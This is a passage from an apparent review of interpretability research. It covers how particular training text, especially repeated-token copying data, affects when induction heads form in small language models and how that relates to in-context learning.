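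In Pythia-14M, adding up to 50,000 synthetic sequences worked better than adding the same number of natural high-scoring ones, but at 100,000 the natural sequences worked better. Chen and colleagues think this is because the synthetic sequences become too similar to one another. Natural sequences also worked better when spread over steps 900 to 1,400 than when inserted all at once. The added text did not noticeably worsen the models' loss on Wikipedia text or their recall of facts.

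### Uneven influence, evenly spread

The highest-scoring tenth of the sequences carries up to half of the total positive influence. Chen and colleagues looked in Pythia-14M for clusters of these sequences that might explain when a head forms. They divided the window into intervals of 100 steps and found about the same number of high-scoring sequences, with about the same scores, in each.

These findings are compatible because one concerns differences between sequences and the other concerns differences between batches. A few sequences matter much more than the rest, but random shuffling gives every stretch of training nearly the same share of them. A batch of 1,024 sequences will contain about 102 from the top tenth, typically give or take 10. Over 100 steps, the total will be about 10,240, give or take 100, or 1%.

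Shuffling alone would spread almost any common kind of text this evenly. The even spread is good evidence against a trigger in the data, but we can learn little from it about how induction heads work. The analysis also covers only steps 1,000 to 1,999, although the paper describes the spread as extending across all of training.

In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues replaced the high-scoring sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring ones from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. The head developed about equally well in all three cases. When they used random sequences instead, the head did worse by more than three standard errors. So the head benefits from a certain kind of text, and it matters little which of these sequences supply it.

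In the most extreme test, the researchers masked 95% of the sequences in the window, and the head's score still rose substantially. They conclude that induction heads build up steadily, forming once the model has trained on enough tokens, and that high-scoring text makes them form sooner.

A simple version of this idea explains the results for the top tenth. If a head's progress were proportional to the total influence of what the model reads, masking sequences with half of that influence would double the time needed. Masking a random tenth would add only 11%. (The true slowdown could be greater, because some sequences have negative scores, which makes the top tenth a larger share of the net total.)

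The same calculation fails for the 95% test. If the number of tokens determined when the head formed, it should have taken 20 times as long, and its score should hardly have moved within the window. The likely reason is that the researchers chose the masked sequences at random. Each batch still had about 51 active sequences with the usual mixture of text, including about five from the top tenth. Their average gradient is noisier but points in roughly the same direction, and Adam largely corrects for differences in gradient size. This is much like training with a smaller batch. By the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, a 20-fold smaller batch multiplies the number of updates before onset by 20^0.37, or about 3. The result therefore supports the idea that no special batch is required, but it doesn't show that heads form after a fixed number of tokens or that they can form without high-scoring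 text.

### Heads without practice at copying

Models trained without the top tenth of sequences eventually reached about the same induction score as the others. Those sequences therefore affect how quickly the head forms, but it can form without them. However, the remaining 90% of the text still gives the model plenty of practice at copying. Two experiments removed much more of that practice.

Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on the Pile for 19,900 steps, using Pythia's settings. The model read all the text, but the loss excluded any token that completed a pair already seen in the sequence, which was 31.7% of tokens. To check whether losing training signal had an effect by itself, they also trained a model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens excluded from the loss.

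By step 5,000, an ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time. The model with random exclusions did so 93.5% of the time, and the model without practice at copying only 13.3%. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads scored above 80% on prefix matching at some point during training, compared with one in the model without practice. Six of that model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

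Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, got a similar result in a two-layer model with 3 million weights. They chose tokens using a method from Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, which measures how a part of a finished model responds to small changes in the data. With the rest of the model fixed, the method makes small random changes to one head's weights. If the changes that raise the model's overall loss also tend to raise the loss on a certain token, the head probably helps to predict that token. The score is

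χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in overall loss from changing only that head, ℓ is the loss on the token and L is the overall loss. Across all the heads, one of the main patterns in these scores separated repeated pairs of tokens from word endings.

Wang and Murfet retrained the model after multiplying the loss on tokens at the repeated end of this pattern by zero, one, two or four, using four seeds for each setting. With a multiplier of zero, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With two and four, they formed earlier and ended up stronger. Ordinary models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of four often had three.

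Induction heads can therefore form without any given tenth of the text, but few form without a training signal that rewards copying. Near-copies, such as the same word with and without a leading space, may have helped the few that formed in the billion-parameter model. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those as well, copying got even worse.

### What the change in in-context learning means

Chen and colleagues tracked an in-context learning score in their retrained models to test Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads drive in-context learning. The score was the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens, a slight variation on the original. Masking the high-scoring sequences weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning, and repeating those sequences strengthened both.

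The researchers call this direct causal evidence for the link, but allow that a hidden common cause remains possible. For instance, the change of text could have affected the heads and in-context learning separately. The score also depends heavily on copying, so text that teaches copying would very likely improve it.

The experiment by Şahin and colleagues helps separate copying from other uses of context. They tested 34 tasks in which the model sees a few examples and must produce an answer of the same kind, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the model without practice at copying averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Both began to acquire the ability at about the same time. When the answer could appear among the examples, their averages were close, at 19.5% and 20.6% respectively.

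The usual in-context learning score, by contrast, improved suddenly in the ordinary model and appeared to get worse in the other. When the researchers calculated it only at positions where copying couldn't help, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models had similar scores. The parallel change that Chen and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that the heads support copying from context. It is much weaker evidence that they support working out a task from examples, since that ability can develop with few working induction heads. The main comparison used one run of each kind, but two further seeds and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

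### The same text at different stages

Chen and colleagues took high-scoring text from different parts of the recorded data, but they always trained the model on it at about the time the induction head was forming. Lee and colleagues asked what happens when a model trains on such text at other times.

They used a different kind of influence function, which doesn't require the model to be at a minimum. Starting from a checkpoint, they repeatedly moved the weights a little, using gradients and random noise, and recorded the losses on many examples. The influence between examples i and j is

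−Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the value is negative, and training more on one example should lower the loss on the other.

This influence can change direction during training. In a small network that learned the features of plants and animals, giving "dog" extra weight at first helped the network learn "sparrow", because it was learning to tell animals from plants. Later, the extra weight hindered learning "sparrow", because the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. When the researchers removed "dog" for short periods at different stages of training, the effect on other examples was largest at about the times predicted from its influence.

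In Pythia-14M, the tokens that complete repeated pairs began to have a positive influence on one another at around step 128. This influence grew until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Lee and colleagues retrained the model with checkpoints every 100 steps and found that the induction score started to rise just before the influence did. This is expected because disturbing a working induction head affects the loss on all repeated tokens at once. A rise in this influence may therefore be a sign that a head is already forming rather than an advance warning.

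The most direct test used a model with 3 million weights. Every run had the same starting weights and data order. For 500 steps, the researchers made tokens in repeated pairs count four times as much toward the loss. They started this period at a different point in each run. In the unaltered run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000.

Extra weight at the start of training delayed induction heads or stopped them from forming properly. Applying it between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference to when they formed. Applying it between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, sped them up, with heads appearing as early as step 5,000. The researchers seem to have run each version once, so the boundaries between these periods are uncertain.

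This is hard to reconcile with Wang and Murfet's result. Their models also had 3 million parameters, and formed induction heads sooner when repeated tokens counted four times as much in the loss from the first step onwards. The two groups chose their tokens differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. The extra weight may also do some harm early in training, but help more than it harms if it continues into the period when the heads can form. The sudden return to normal weights after 500 steps might also disrupt a model that had begun to adapt to the altered loss.
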